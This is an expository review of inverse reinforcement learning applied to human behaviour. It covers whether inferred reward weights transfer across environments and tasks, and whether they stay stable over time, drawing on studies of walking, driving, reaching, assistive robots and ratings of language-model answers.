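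Kim and colleagues fitted a separate reward for each participant. They call the reward "shared" because one person's four policies share it. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.86 compare two methods applied to the same person, so they don't show that different people have similar rewards. The accuracy figures also cover the same person, in new instances of the same task. Kim and colleagues interpret each reward as describing one participant in one environment, and do not transfer it to an environment that works differently.

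### Comparing people who plan differently

Suppose two riders both value the viewpoint at 6 points and the café at 1, but one has a discount factor of 0.8 and the other 0.95. An investigator who assumes 0.99 for both will infer that the viewpoint is worth 0.71 points to the first rider and 4.0 to the second, so the second will seem to care more than five times as much about the view, even though their tastes are identical. The investigator can also mistake different tastes for identical ones. A rider with a discount factor of 0.99 who values the viewpoint at 0.71 points would make the same choices as the rider with a discount factor of 0.8 who values it at 6, and the investigator would report that their preferences are the same.

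Collecting more Saturdays from each rider would make the estimated weights more precise without correcting these errors. Averaging over a large group may not remove the errors either, because planning may differ systematically between kinds of people. If impulsive drivers plan differently near other cars, as the highway results tentatively suggest, a model that assumes everyone has the same foresight could make that difference look like a different attitude to risk. Similarly, new and experienced users of a service may appear to want different things when they differ only in what they know about it.

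An investigator can check whether an apparent difference in taste is really a difference in planning by giving everyone the same choices at several distances and estimating each person's discount factor or planning depth along with their weights. If the difference disappears when the planning parameters can vary, the data don't support a difference in taste. If it remains, the conclusion no longer assumes that everyone plans alike, though it still depends on the chosen family of planners.

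## Whether a person's weights hold in new tasks and surroundings

Even an investigator who correctly models how a person plans can infer weights that work in one environment but not in another. The rider who hates waiting and the rider who hates cobbles, for example, made the same choices at the level crossing until the timetable changed. In principle, observing the person in a second environment can show which weights are right. But with limited observations, the wrong weights may fit the person's choices in both environments almost as well as the right ones.

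*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the wrong reward is the exact opposite of the true one. A passenger travels by bus between a park and a market and gains 1 point whenever they are in the park. Every town has a red bus line and a blue one. The table compares this passenger with one who loses 1 point in the park, using β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

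| Town | Where the buses go | Park lover takes blue | Park hater takes blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both lines end at the market on 75% of trips | 50% | 50% |
| Second | Both lines end at the market on 25% of trips, except that the red line from the market returns there on 30% | 51% (from the market) | 49% (from the market) |
| Third | From the market, both lines go to the park; from the park, red goes to the market and blue returns to the park | 66% (from the park) | 36% (from the park) |

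The first two towns together pass the rank test for identifying the reward, so a perfect record would show whether a passenger loves or hates parks. But with 300 recorded choices at the second town's market, there is about a one in three chance that a park lover's record will look more like a park hater's. An investigator who trusted that record would make badly wrong predictions for the third town.

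### Ignorance that does not matter

Predicting behaviour in one particular new place may not require the full reward. A cyclist's enjoyment of sunshine never shows in their choice of route, but it won't affect their routes in the next town either. Rolland and colleagues found the exact condition under which two observed environments are enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third. Their identifiability test uses a matrix, M₁₂, built from the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments. Adding the third environment in the same way gives a larger matrix, M₁₂₃. Every reward that fits the first two environments produces the right behaviour in the third if and only if

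rank(M₁₂₃) = rank(M₁₂) + |S|

where |S| is the number of states. The third environment brings |S| new unknowns, one value for each state. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations only determine those unknowns, so watching the person there would reveal nothing more about the reward. If it rises further, at least one reward fits both observed environments and leads to the wrong behaviour in the third.

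Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the traveller one square further on each move. Because nobody controls the wind, no number of simulated experts could reveal the full reward. But after four experts, each facing a different mix of wind directions, a fifth added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward gave the right policy under a new mix. They could not identify the reward in the company investment model either, but the reward they recovered also passed the transfer test. The test used a third environment, with productivity shocks 15 times as large as the larger of those in the two observed environments.

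### How estimation errors grow

The rank condition assumes that the investigator knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how different two environments are. The reward changes that leave behaviour unaltered in an environment form a flat surface in the space of all possible rewards. If the surfaces of two environments are nearly parallel, a change that is invisible in one is almost invisible in the other. Principal angles measure the tilt between the surfaces. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is invisible everywhere, so the next angle, θ, decides how well the reward transfers. If the observed behaviour in both environments is within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, then in any new environment the policy computed from that reward loses at most

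ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

by the person's true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the decision problem and on how consistently the person chooses. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times as large.

The constants in the bound are a serious practical problem. Under the usual entropy model, with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and β = 1, one factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bound covers the worst case and may be possible to improve. Their simulations support the role of the angle. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and the recovered reward transferred better to new conditions when stronger winds made the two environments more different. But each expert supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations, far more than most studies of people can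 collect.

A second theorem covers an investigator who has seen only one environment. The loss in a new environment stays small if the fit is good and the largest principal angle between the old and new environments is small. That angle is small when the two environments have nearly equal transition probabilities. At the level crossing, for example, if the barrier were down on 48 per cent of mornings instead of 50, the rider who hates waiting would use the crossing 51 per cent of the time and the rider who hates cobbles 50 per cent, so confusing the two would change the investigator's prediction by only one percentage point.

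### Choosing where to observe

If demonstrations are hard to collect, it matters which environments they come from. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-phase method that lets the investigator pick environments from a fixed list. The method assumes a linear reward with known features.

1. Visit the environments in turn until the estimated weights are reasonably reliable.
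2. For each environment, calculate how much a demonstration there would add to what is already known about the weights. Observe the person where this information gain is largest, update the weights and repeat.

An environment's information gain is large when behaviour there depends strongly on a combination of weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the current weights in an environment is at most that environment's information gain multiplied by a measure of sampling error, which is the same for all environments. The rule therefore selects the environment where the weights might transfer worst. After the first phase, the upper limit on the loss across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of the list's length.

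For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. If none of the available towns has cobbled streets, more rides in those towns will not show how the cyclist feels about cobbles, so forecasts for a cobbled town will remain uncertain.

In a test with 100 random mazes, selecting mazes by information gain from the start needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 demonstrations, so its first phase was probably longer than necessary. The information-gain rule often selected mazes with no route to any goal. When such a maze is open, the simulated person wanders at random, which shows that all the squares they can reach are equally rewarding.

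Villin and colleagues also measured the largest loss across 1,000 environments not used in training. When the training environments were unevenly varied, with some much more isolated than others, the loss was 0.13 when they were chosen by information gain and 0.20 when they were visited in turn. Inferring a reward from one fixed environment gave a loss of 0.24, worse than the 0.20 from copying the behaviour demonstrated there. The same ordering held when the training environments were evenly varied. The usual argument for inferring rewards rather than copying policies therefore depends on observing enough different environments. All the demonstrations came from simulated experts who chose exactly as the model assumed.

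### Solving for the old and new environments together

Sometimes the investigator has few demonstrations from the old environment but plenty of data on how the new one works. A reward fitted to limited data never satisfies the old environment's equations exactly. If the investigator then holds that reward fixed while computing the best policy for the new environment, they treat the remaining error as part of the person's preferences.

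In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) solve the equations for the old and new environments together, using a coupled minimax method. One set of functions represents the values in the two environments, and an opposing set detects and penalises violations of the equations. Near the solution, solving jointly in effect adds a correction to the new environment's equations that cancels the reward error implied by the remaining misfit in the old ones. Only second-order effects of the misfit remain, so halving a small misfit cuts the resulting error to about a quarter, whereas in the two-step method it cuts the error to half.

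Errors in the estimated transition probabilities still affect both methods. The joint method also leaves the reward ambiguous, so Hao and colleagues use an anchor action to select one version of the reward. In their experiment, the anchor action is giving no treatment.

That experiment used a simulator of sepsis patients with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. With 2,500 episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, the joint method forecast how well treatment would go much more accurately, cutting the mean squared error in the estimated values of patients' states from 83.4 to 6.7. However, it chose treatments only slightly better. Regret, the shortfall of the resulting treatment policy from the best one, fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

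### Averaging over every reward that fits

An investigator with only one environment and no further information still has to choose among the rewards that fit the person's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three approaches. Many methods use any reward that fits, which works well only if that reward happens to be close to the true one. A more cautious approach is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. A compromise is to choose the policy with the smallest average loss over all the rewards that fit.

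As in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, this amounts to planning with the average reward, or centroid. At the level crossing, suppose the investigator considers only the two riders and weights them equally. The average reward has a penalty of 1 point for waiting and 0.5 for cobbles. If the barrier is down on 10 per cent of mornings, this reward predicts that the rider will use the crossing 60 per cent of the time. The true figure is 69 per cent for one rider and 50 per cent for the other, so the prediction is off by 9 percentage points for the first and 10 for the second.

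For a full space of rewards, the answer depends on how the investigator weights them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more probable than others before the investigator has seen any behaviour. They therefore construct weightings that treat all relevant policies equally in the observed environment. With these weightings, the centroids have simple formulas, up to rescaling.

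| Assumed behaviour | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the person takes a in s, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy | ln π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann choice over optimal values | ln π(a given s) minus the logarithm of the most probable action's probability |

The maximum causal entropy centroid is what Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator, a copy of the policy. In simulations on a grid with reversed direction commands, an agent planning with the centroids mostly tried to replay the demonstrator's actions in the squares the demonstrator had visited. This is a reasonable fallback, but it is close to imitation. To get more than that, an investigator has to add information, such as a short list of features or a second environment.

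### Walking under four instructions

All these guarantees assume that the person's reward stays the same, which only studies of people can check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, had 25 undergraduates walk through a virtual room, 8.5 metres by 7.3, wearing a head-mounted display. A grey path led to a goal, and the room also contained 12 blue spheres to collect and 12 red cubes to avoid. The students completed four trials under each of four instructions, always in this order:

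1. Follow the path.
2. Follow the path and avoid the obstacles.
3. Follow the path and collect the targets.
4. Do all three.

The layout of the path and objects changed on every trial. The experimenters offered no money, and asked the students to walk normally while giving some priority to the parts of the task named in the instructions. Students heard a fanfare when they hit a relevant target, a buzzer when they hit a relevant obstacle, and a soft pop when they hit an irrelevant object.

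Zhang and colleagues treated the path, the targets and the obstacles as separate modules, each with its own reward r and discount factor γ. The value of a step a is the sum of the contributions of all the objects:

Q(s, a) = Σₙ Σₘ rₙ γₙ^d(s, a, n, m)

Here n is the module, m is an object within it, and d is the distance to that object after the step. The path counts as a series of waypoints. Suppose a target is worth 0.18 with a discount factor of 0.77, and an obstacle is worth −0.42 with a discount factor of 0.68. A step forward would leave a walker two units from the target and one from the obstacle, for a total of 0.11 − 0.29 = −0.18. A step to the side would leave the walker three units from both the target and the obstacle, for a total of 0.08 − 0.13 = −0.05, so the side step is better.

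In this formula, the discount factor controls how far an object's influence reaches. At ten units, an obstacle with γ = 0.68 keeps about 2 per cent of its influence, while a waypoint with γ = 0.94 keeps about half. The formula scores each object as if the person would walk straight to it. This avoids planning over the whole room, but it cannot represent a plan in which collecting one target makes another easier to reach.

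The researchers estimated the rewards and discount factors by maximum likelihood, using a Boltzmann model of choice among 16 directions. They fitted the model to three of a person's trials under one instruction and predicted the fourth, which tests whether the estimates transfer to a new layout of the same task. The table shows the average angle, in degrees, between the predicted direction and the one the person took.

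| Instruction | Fitted rewards and discount factors | Rewards set by the instruction, fitted discount factors | IRL without modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 17.9 | 17.7 | 53.9 |
| Path and obstacles | 27.4 | 27.7 | 53.4 |
| Path and targets | 27.0 | 30.0 | 59.9 |
| All three | 27.7 | 29.8 | 51.1 |

The modular model predicted behavior in new layouts far better than the earlier method, but most of that success did not depend on fitting each person's rewards. In the second column, the rewards are based only on what the experimenters asked for, with 1 or −1 for every relevant module and 0 for every irrelevant one. The errors are at most three degrees larger than with the fitted rewards.

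### Combining rewards from two tasks

Zhang and colleagues then tested transfer between instructions. For each person, they took the obstacle reward from the second condition and the target reward from the third, and averaged the path rewards from both. They rescaled these three rewards and compared them with the rewards estimated directly in the fourth condition. They combined the discount factors in a similar way. The table gives the averages over all 25 people.

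| | Target | Obstacle | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, combined from two conditions | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Reward, estimated in the fourth | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |
| Discount factor, combined | 0.773 | 0.689 | 0.928 |
| Discount factor, estimated in the fourth | 0.768 | 0.679 | 0.936 |

The averages agree closely. The researchers conclude that, in this setting, the modules relevant to an instruction are independent and transferable. They also report that rewards and discount factors for irrelevant modules were unstable.

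Agreement between group averages doesn't show that each person's weights stayed the same. Suppose half the walkers had a target reward of 0.27 in the third condition and the other half had 0.09. If the two halves swapped values in the fourth, the average would still be 0.18. The estimates vary enough between people to allow such changes. The combined target reward has a standard error of 0.018 across 25 people, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09, or half the average. Some of that spread must be estimation error, and some may be real differences between people.

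The paper's supplement shows the rewards of all 25 people. Zhang and colleagues used an analysis of variance and report that rewards differed among people given the same instruction. They also report that each person's relative rewards shifted in line with the instructions. But people can differ within every condition and still rank differently from one condition to the next. A more direct test would use each walker's combined rewards to predict their own steps in the fourth condition, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than ones made from the group's average rewards.

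Rescaling the three rewards to add up to 1 also leaves only relative priorities, so a walker who became twice as consistent would look the same. Combining the target reward from one condition with the obstacle reward from another assumes that walkers were equally consistent in both. The combined task always came last, but this is a smaller concern because an earlier experiment in the same virtual environment, with a balanced order, found no obvious order effects.

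On average, people gave obstacles more weight when told to avoid them and targets more weight when told to collect them. The target reward of 0.18 is therefore partly a response to the experimenter's request, and there is no reason to expect the same value from someone who comes across blue spheres without instructions. Even when obstacles were irrelevant, people gave them some weight, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be a habit from walking around real ones.

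### Separating the person from the task

One way to handle weights that change with instructions is to model the change explicitly. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) write a person's reward in each task as θ + R, where θ is the person's own reward, which stays the same across tasks, and R is a known reward specific to the task. In their driving example, R rewards successful parallel parking and θ includes courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

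If the investigator can choose the tasks, a binary search like Amin and Singh's finds θ. For each state, the investigator adjusts a known task reward for staying there, rather than the odds of a gamble, until the person is nearly indifferent between staying and moving to a reference state worth zero.

More realistically, the tasks arrive in an order that the investigator doesn't control. A machine proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal is worse than optimal by more than a tolerance ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) containing every value of θ still possible, and acts as if θ were at its centre. Each such mistake rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a plane through the centre, and the machine draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. With d features, the number of mistakes is at most on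 the order of d² ln(d/ε), however many tasks arrive. The machine may never learn θ completely, because if every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake.

The guarantee needs an optimal person, a constant θ and a task reward on the same scale as the person's own concerns. Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, relax the last requirement by making the weights in task i

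wᵢ = θ + kᵢRᵢ

where the unknown number kᵢ expresses how much the person cares about the task. Suppose a therapist advises neck stretches in some sessions. If a person's weight on them is 1.5 with the advice and 0.5 without it, then θ is 0.5 and the advice adds 1. If the therapist gave the advice in every session, the investigator would see only the total of 1.5 and couldn't divide it.

Woodworth and colleagues tried the method with four people aged 20 to 24, who exercised with a robot about twice a day for five days. In each ten-minute session, participants saw a physical therapist's advice for one of six problems, such as poor neck posture, and then chose freely among 16 exercises. The researchers fitted θ and k so that each person's choices scored higher than the alternatives, by a margin that grows with how different the alternatives are. The fitting method allows exceptions but penalises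 them, along with large values of θ. It also pulls each k towards a positive number, on the assumption that people tend to take the advice.

The robot predicted the length of the next session more accurately as it observed more sessions, though with diminishing returns. The model also inferred that one participant preferred standing exercises and exercises for the back. These results suggest that the robot learned something about its users, but Woodworth and colleagues had no independent measure of the participants' preferences. They also don't compare the predictions with a simple rule, such as assuming that the next session will be as long as the average of the earlier ones. The tasks were also similar, since only the advice changed. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same θ would help the robot in a kitchen, one of the uses the researchers have in mind.

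The walking study is a harder test of a lasting personal part. When the instructions leave targets out, R gives them no reward, so a walker's target reward should equal θ and be the same whether or not the instructions mention obstacles. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the unstable rewards were those for irrelevant modules. People's uninstructed interest in the spheres may really have depended on what else they were doing. The estimates may also have been poor, because each trial supplied only about 100 data points and it is hard to tell whether a person who ignores the spheres gives them zero or slightly positive value. Many more trials per person would reduce the estimation error but would not remove a real dependence on the task.

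## Whether a person's weights are stable over time

A person can do the same task on two occasions and appear to have different weights. For example, the cyclist's rides this spring and next might give estimated trade-off ratios of 1.6 and 2.0 minutes per climb. The cyclist may have come to dislike hills more, or the estimates may differ only because each is based on a limited number of irregular choices. Two estimates from one person rarely show which explanation is right, so researchers measure many people twice and check whether those with high estimates the first time tend to have high ones again.

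### Lasting differences, passing changes and error

When an investigator estimates the trade-off ratios of many riders in several seasons, each estimate has three sources of variation. Riders differ from one another in lasting ways, with variance τ². Each rider also departs from their own long-run ratio in a particular season, with variance ω². The third source is estimation error, with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of recorded choices. If the three are independent,

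reliability = τ² / (τ² + ω² + σ²/n)

This is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from lasting differences between riders. It is also the expected correlation between estimates from two seasons, because a rider's two estimates have only the lasting part in common.

To assess test–retest reliability, researchers measure the same people on separate occasions. They usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the estimated share of the total variance that is due to differences between people. An ICC of 1 means that all the variation is between people, and 0 means that none of it is. In a small sample, the ICC can be negative if two estimates for the same person typically differ more than estimates for two different people.

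In the table, riders' lasting ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes per climb, and seasonal departures from those ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3. An estimate from a hundred mornings has a standard error of 0.25, roughly the same as for the cyclist.

| Record for each rider | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mornings in one spring | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.625) | 0.26 |
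| 100 mornings in one spring | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0625) | 0.62 |
| Unlimited mornings in one spring | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) | 0.74 |
| 25 mornings in each of four seasons | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0225 + 0.0625) | 0.75 |

Recording more mornings in the same spring reduces only the estimation error. A rider who is unusually averse to hills this spring is unusually averse every morning, so the extra data make the estimate of this spring's ratio more precise but don't change ω². Spreading the same 100 mornings over four seasons divides ω² by four, which helps slightly more than an unlimited record of one season would.

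Split-half reliability requires only one session. The investigator divides the data in two, estimates the weights in each half and correlates the results. But both halves contain the same seasonal departure, so the calculation counts ω² as lasting variance. For riders with 100 spring mornings, the two halves of 50 would correlate at 0.73, which the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts to 0.84 for the full hundred. The correlation with next spring's estimates would be only 0.62.

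Reliability also depends on how much people differ. In a town where lasting ratios have a standard deviation of only 0.1 minutes, 100 mornings would give a reliability of 0.14 even if no rider ever changed. A correlation also does not detect changes that everyone shares. If electric bicycles reduced every rider's ratio by half a minute, the correlation would stay at 0.62. The version of the ICC that measures absolute agreement would fall to about 0.47, because it counts the shared shift as disagreement. That version is the relevant one for anybody who plans to use last year's numbers unchanged.

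### A separate reward for each driver

*Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the highway experiment whose data Kim and colleagues later reanalysed. Forty-seven students drove a simulated car with the arrow keys, earning points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed and losing 200 points for a crash. The researchers used adversarial IRL to fit a separate neural reward to each driver. The resulting policies predicted 64 per cent of actions, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among the five options.

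The study aimed to measure impulsivity. Drivers who described themselves as more impulsive on a standard questionnaire had lower scores in the task, with a correlation of −0.46. Two traditional laboratory measures of impulsivity hardly correlated with the questionnaire. More impulsive drivers also had a higher inferred reward for the situation between 1.8 and 1.2 seconds before changing lanes to overtake.

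The main article reports no reliability for the inferred rewards. It gives a split-half reliability of 0.72 for the task score, comparing the first half of the session with the second, but this doesn't show that the rewards are reliable, because people with the same score can have very different rewards. For example, a fast driver who crashes now and then can score the same as a slower, more careful one. The article also contains a second figure of 0.72, which is the correlation between people's questionnaire results and predictions made from their inferred rewards.

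The link with the questionnaire is still indirect evidence of something lasting, since pure noise would not predict anything. In a large sample, a measure's correlation with another measure cannot exceed the square root of its own reliability unless the errors in the two are related, so a true correlation of 0.72 would require a reliability of at least 0.52. But Lee and colleagues made their predictions from the reward measures that had already correlated with the questionnaire in the same 47 people, so the 0.72 is probably too high.

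A larger study from the same laboratory found a weaker link, though it used a different task and questionnaire. Jeong and Ahn (2026), in *A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior*, fitted one reward model to each of 309 people crossing simulated roads. In people held out for testing, features of the rewards predicted self-reported risk-taking with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for simple summaries of behaviour. The rewards added some information, but a correlation of 0.31 is possible even if their reliability is only about 0.1.

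### Agreement between training runs

The neural reward inferred for a person can also change when their behaviour does not, because training starts from random numbers. When Kim and colleagues retrained the standard adversarial method on the same recordings, each participant's rewards from the two runs correlated at about 0.85 for road crossing and 0.83 for driving. Since the behaviour was identical in both runs, these correlations measure how reproducible the fitting is.

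Variation between runs adds a fourth term to the bottom of the reliability formula. If φ² is its variance,

agreement between runs = (τ² + ω² + σ²/n) / (τ² + ω² + σ²/n + φ²)

Agreement between runs can be close to 1 even if τ² is zero and people have no lasting differences, so high agreement is not evidence of stability. Low agreement does limit how well a retest can be expected to agree, because a retest includes the same variation in fitting plus other variation. Kim and colleagues measured a weakly reproducible shift in planning depth on the highway. A retest of that shift with one run per session could not be expected to agree better than two runs on the same data, although averaging several runs would raise the limit.

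The correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 also compare rewards across situations within one participant. Most drivers dislike coming close to a crash, so the rewards of two strangers might correlate highly too. To demonstrate stability, a study would have to show that a driver's reward in March resembles the same driver's reward in June more closely than it resembles other people's.

### Retests of how people learn and choose

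Psychologists have done more retesting with forward models of reinforcement learning, in which the experimenter sets the rewards and the model describes how a person learns about them. A typical task offers two slot machines with unknown odds. The model updates the person's expectation Q after each payout r by

new Q = Q + α (r − Q)

where α is the learning rate. Someone who expects half a coin, receives one and has a learning rate of 0.2 will next expect 0.6. A second parameter, reward sensitivity, sets how strongly payouts influence choice.

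Parameters from controlled laboratory tasks often show limited stability across sessions, according to Kim and colleagues, who cite, among others, a large retest study of self-regulation measures by Enkavi and colleagues (2019). In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, people played many short runs of a learning game, and the game's parameters were about as reliable as momentary states. *EMOTICOM*, a battery of psychological tests, includes learning tasks, choices about money and ratings of emotion.

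| Measure | Learning game, ICC | Test battery, ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for wins | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Reward sensitivity | 0.34 | – |
| Discounting of delayed money | – | 0.70 |
| Discounting of uncertain money | – | 0.58 |
| Adjusting bets to the odds of winning | – | 0.75 |
| Ratings of guilt in described situations | – | 0.94 |

This evidence bears only indirectly on inferred reward weights. A learning rate isn't a preference, since someone may learn about slot machines quickly on Monday and slowly on Friday while wanting the coins equally on both days. Reward sensitivity is closer to a weight, but like the overall size of the weights in IRL, it also reflects how consistently the person chooses.

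Practice can have a large effect on how stable a person's estimated weights are. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* studied a task in which people learn when to respond and when to hold back. Their estimated sensitivities to reward and to punishment both rose almost threefold between the first day and three days later, then levelled off. If all the weights in an IRL model rose together like this, it would probably be because the person had got used to the task and was choosing more consistently, not because their tastes had changed. A retest of inferred weights should therefore compare the ratios between weights as well as the raw weights, and include practice before the first measured session.

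Discounting of delayed money is the closest of these measures to a trade-off ratio. People choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and the estimate measures how much money they will give up to avoid waiting. Its reliability of 0.70 is a hopeful sign that inferred trade-offs may also be stable. But people in these tasks are told both the sums and the delays, so they have nothing to learn, and the investigator has few features to separate. In driving or cycling, the investigator has to work out which features the person noticed as well as how much each one mattered.

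### The pace of a reaching arm

A brief search found no study that inferred the same people's reward weights in driving, walking or reaching on more than one day. The closest result concerns how fast people choose to move. In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018) had 38 people point at targets with a straight arm at a comfortable pace. Each session had five blocks of 20 movements, covering angles from 5 to 95 degrees, and participants repeated the measurements within and between sessions.

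On average, a movement took 0.63 seconds plus 0.008 seconds for each degree. The researchers defined vigour as the inverse of that slope, so a person whose movement time increases less with distance has more vigour. Some participants were two to four times as vigorous as others. Differences between people accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in vigour, differences between sessions for 11 per cent and differences between blocks for 17 per cent. With these shares, the reliability formula gives 0.72 for a single block and 0.83 for the average of a session's five blocks. Adding more blocks to a session could not raise reliability above 0.87.

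*How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* reports that people's vigour scores correlated across three levels of effort. All three levels were tested in one solo session, so the correlation is evidence of consistency across conditions but not over time.

Vigour is a feature of behaviour, however, and not a reward weight. Berret and colleagues went on to infer what they call a cost of time. They assumed that a person picks the duration T that minimises L(T) + G(T), where L is the effort of a movement lasting T seconds and G is the cost of time. Slower movements take less effort. At the best duration, the effort saved by moving slightly more slowly exactly offsets the extra cost of time:

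dG/dT = −dL/dT

The researchers used movements of different lengths to find this slope at different durations, then added up the slopes to get each person's cost-of-time curve. They fitted only one curve per person, so they could not compare curves from the same person.

The inferred cost of time is probably somewhat stable, as vigour is, because the logarithm of the parameter that sets the curve's overall height accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in vigour between people. But the curve's three parameters can partly compensate for one another, so each might change from session to session while the curve stays almost the same. Vigour may also be stable because a person's body changes little. People with heavier arms appeared to have a higher cost of time, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers used a measure of effort that ignored the arm's inertia.

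### Weights on features of AI responses

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined individual weights in a task with no long-term planning. They analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 of people's conversations with language models. These people had a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

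The weights were inferred by regressing ratings on 12 features of the text, such as length, lists and headings, and refusal phrases. The reward is linear, as is usual in inverse reinforcement learning, but it is fitted to ratings instead of actions. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the answers it was compared with received 5.56 more points, other features being equal.

To test whether people differed in lasting ways, the researchers let the weight on each feature vary both between participants and between one participant's conversations. The average weight on length was 0.23, in units of each person's own spread of ratings, and participants' lasting weights had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people prefer shorter answers. Lasting differences were statistically significant for five of the 12 features after correction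 for multiple tests. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as they did between people.

The estimates for individuals were nevertheless very unreliable. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately in each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average, with a range of −0.03 to 0.05 across features. People may still have lasting tastes in AI responses, because three conversations per half are too few to reveal differences of the size the study estimated. When the researchers simulated participants who did have lasting differences of that size, using the same number of conversations, the halves correlated at only 0.006 to 0.044. Even with the differences doubled, the correlation was at most 0.133.

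If three conversations give a reliability of 0.044 for length, the highest of the simulated values, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that reaching 0.5 would take roughly 65 similar conversations, and reaching 0.7 would take roughly 150.

The evidence that the differences are real depends mainly on the statistical model. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to rule out there being no lasting differences in the weight on length. But participants' own requests support the model's result, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

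Stated reasons were much more reproducible than inferred weights. After each conversation, participants rated how much attributes such as helpfulness and creativity had mattered in their choice of the best answer. These ratings correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. One explanation is that participants report their reasons directly, while weights have to be inferred from a few differences between answers. Some people also give high ratings to everything, which raises the correlations. When Chen and colleagues compared only the relative importance of the attributes within each person, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.54. The higher correlations are therefore not evidence that people's reasons are more stable than their tastes.

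All these halves come from a single short period in 2023, so a preference that held throughout the study but changed afterwards would count as stable.

### The same people two years later

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants to return in September 2025, and 530 did. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3 per cent in 2023 to 32.3 per cent. Yet when shown their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement, however, and nearly half of the participants edited theirs when given the chance, though most changes were small.

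Behaviour gives a stricter test of stability. Kirk and colleagues trained one language model on the pooled 2023 ratings and another that also learned a representation of each person from that person's ratings. In 2025, participants talked to both without knowing which was which. They rated the personalised model 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale, but their rankings of the models after the conversations showed no statistically significant difference.

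The small advantage is consistent with some of the information in a person's ratings staying useful for two years. But the two models were also trained differently, which could affect their quality for everybody. Giving some participants a model personalised to a stranger would show how much of the advantage came from the match between person and model. The small size of the advantage also doesn't prove that people had changed, because a few dozen ratings may have revealed little about them originally.

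People's judgements are also inconsistent within minutes. Participants rated and ranked the models after each set of conversations, and they ranked their highest-rated model first 68.8 per cent of the time. Any comparison across two years includes this inconsistency.

### How hierarchical estimation changes reliability

An investigator with short records can fit everyone in one hierarchical model. The model estimates each person's weights and how much the weights vary across the group, and it pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. This prevents a rider whose record consists of ten unusual mornings from being given an absurd trade-off ratio. It can also improve the correlation between sessions, but only if some people's estimates move a larger proportion of the way to the average than others'. If every rider's record is equally informative, all the estimates move by the same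 proportion and the correlation doesn't change.

A larger gain comes from fitting both sessions in one model that includes the correlation between a person's true weights on the two occasions. Because the model accounts for estimation error separately, it estimates

τ² / (τ² + ω²)

For the riders with 100 mornings in each spring, this correlation is 0.74, while the correlation between separate estimates is 0.62. The higher figure describes how stable the riders' weights are, and the lower one describes how well an estimate from this spring would predict an estimate from next spring. An investigator who wants to act on one rider's record has to use the lower figure, unless better estimation reduces the error.

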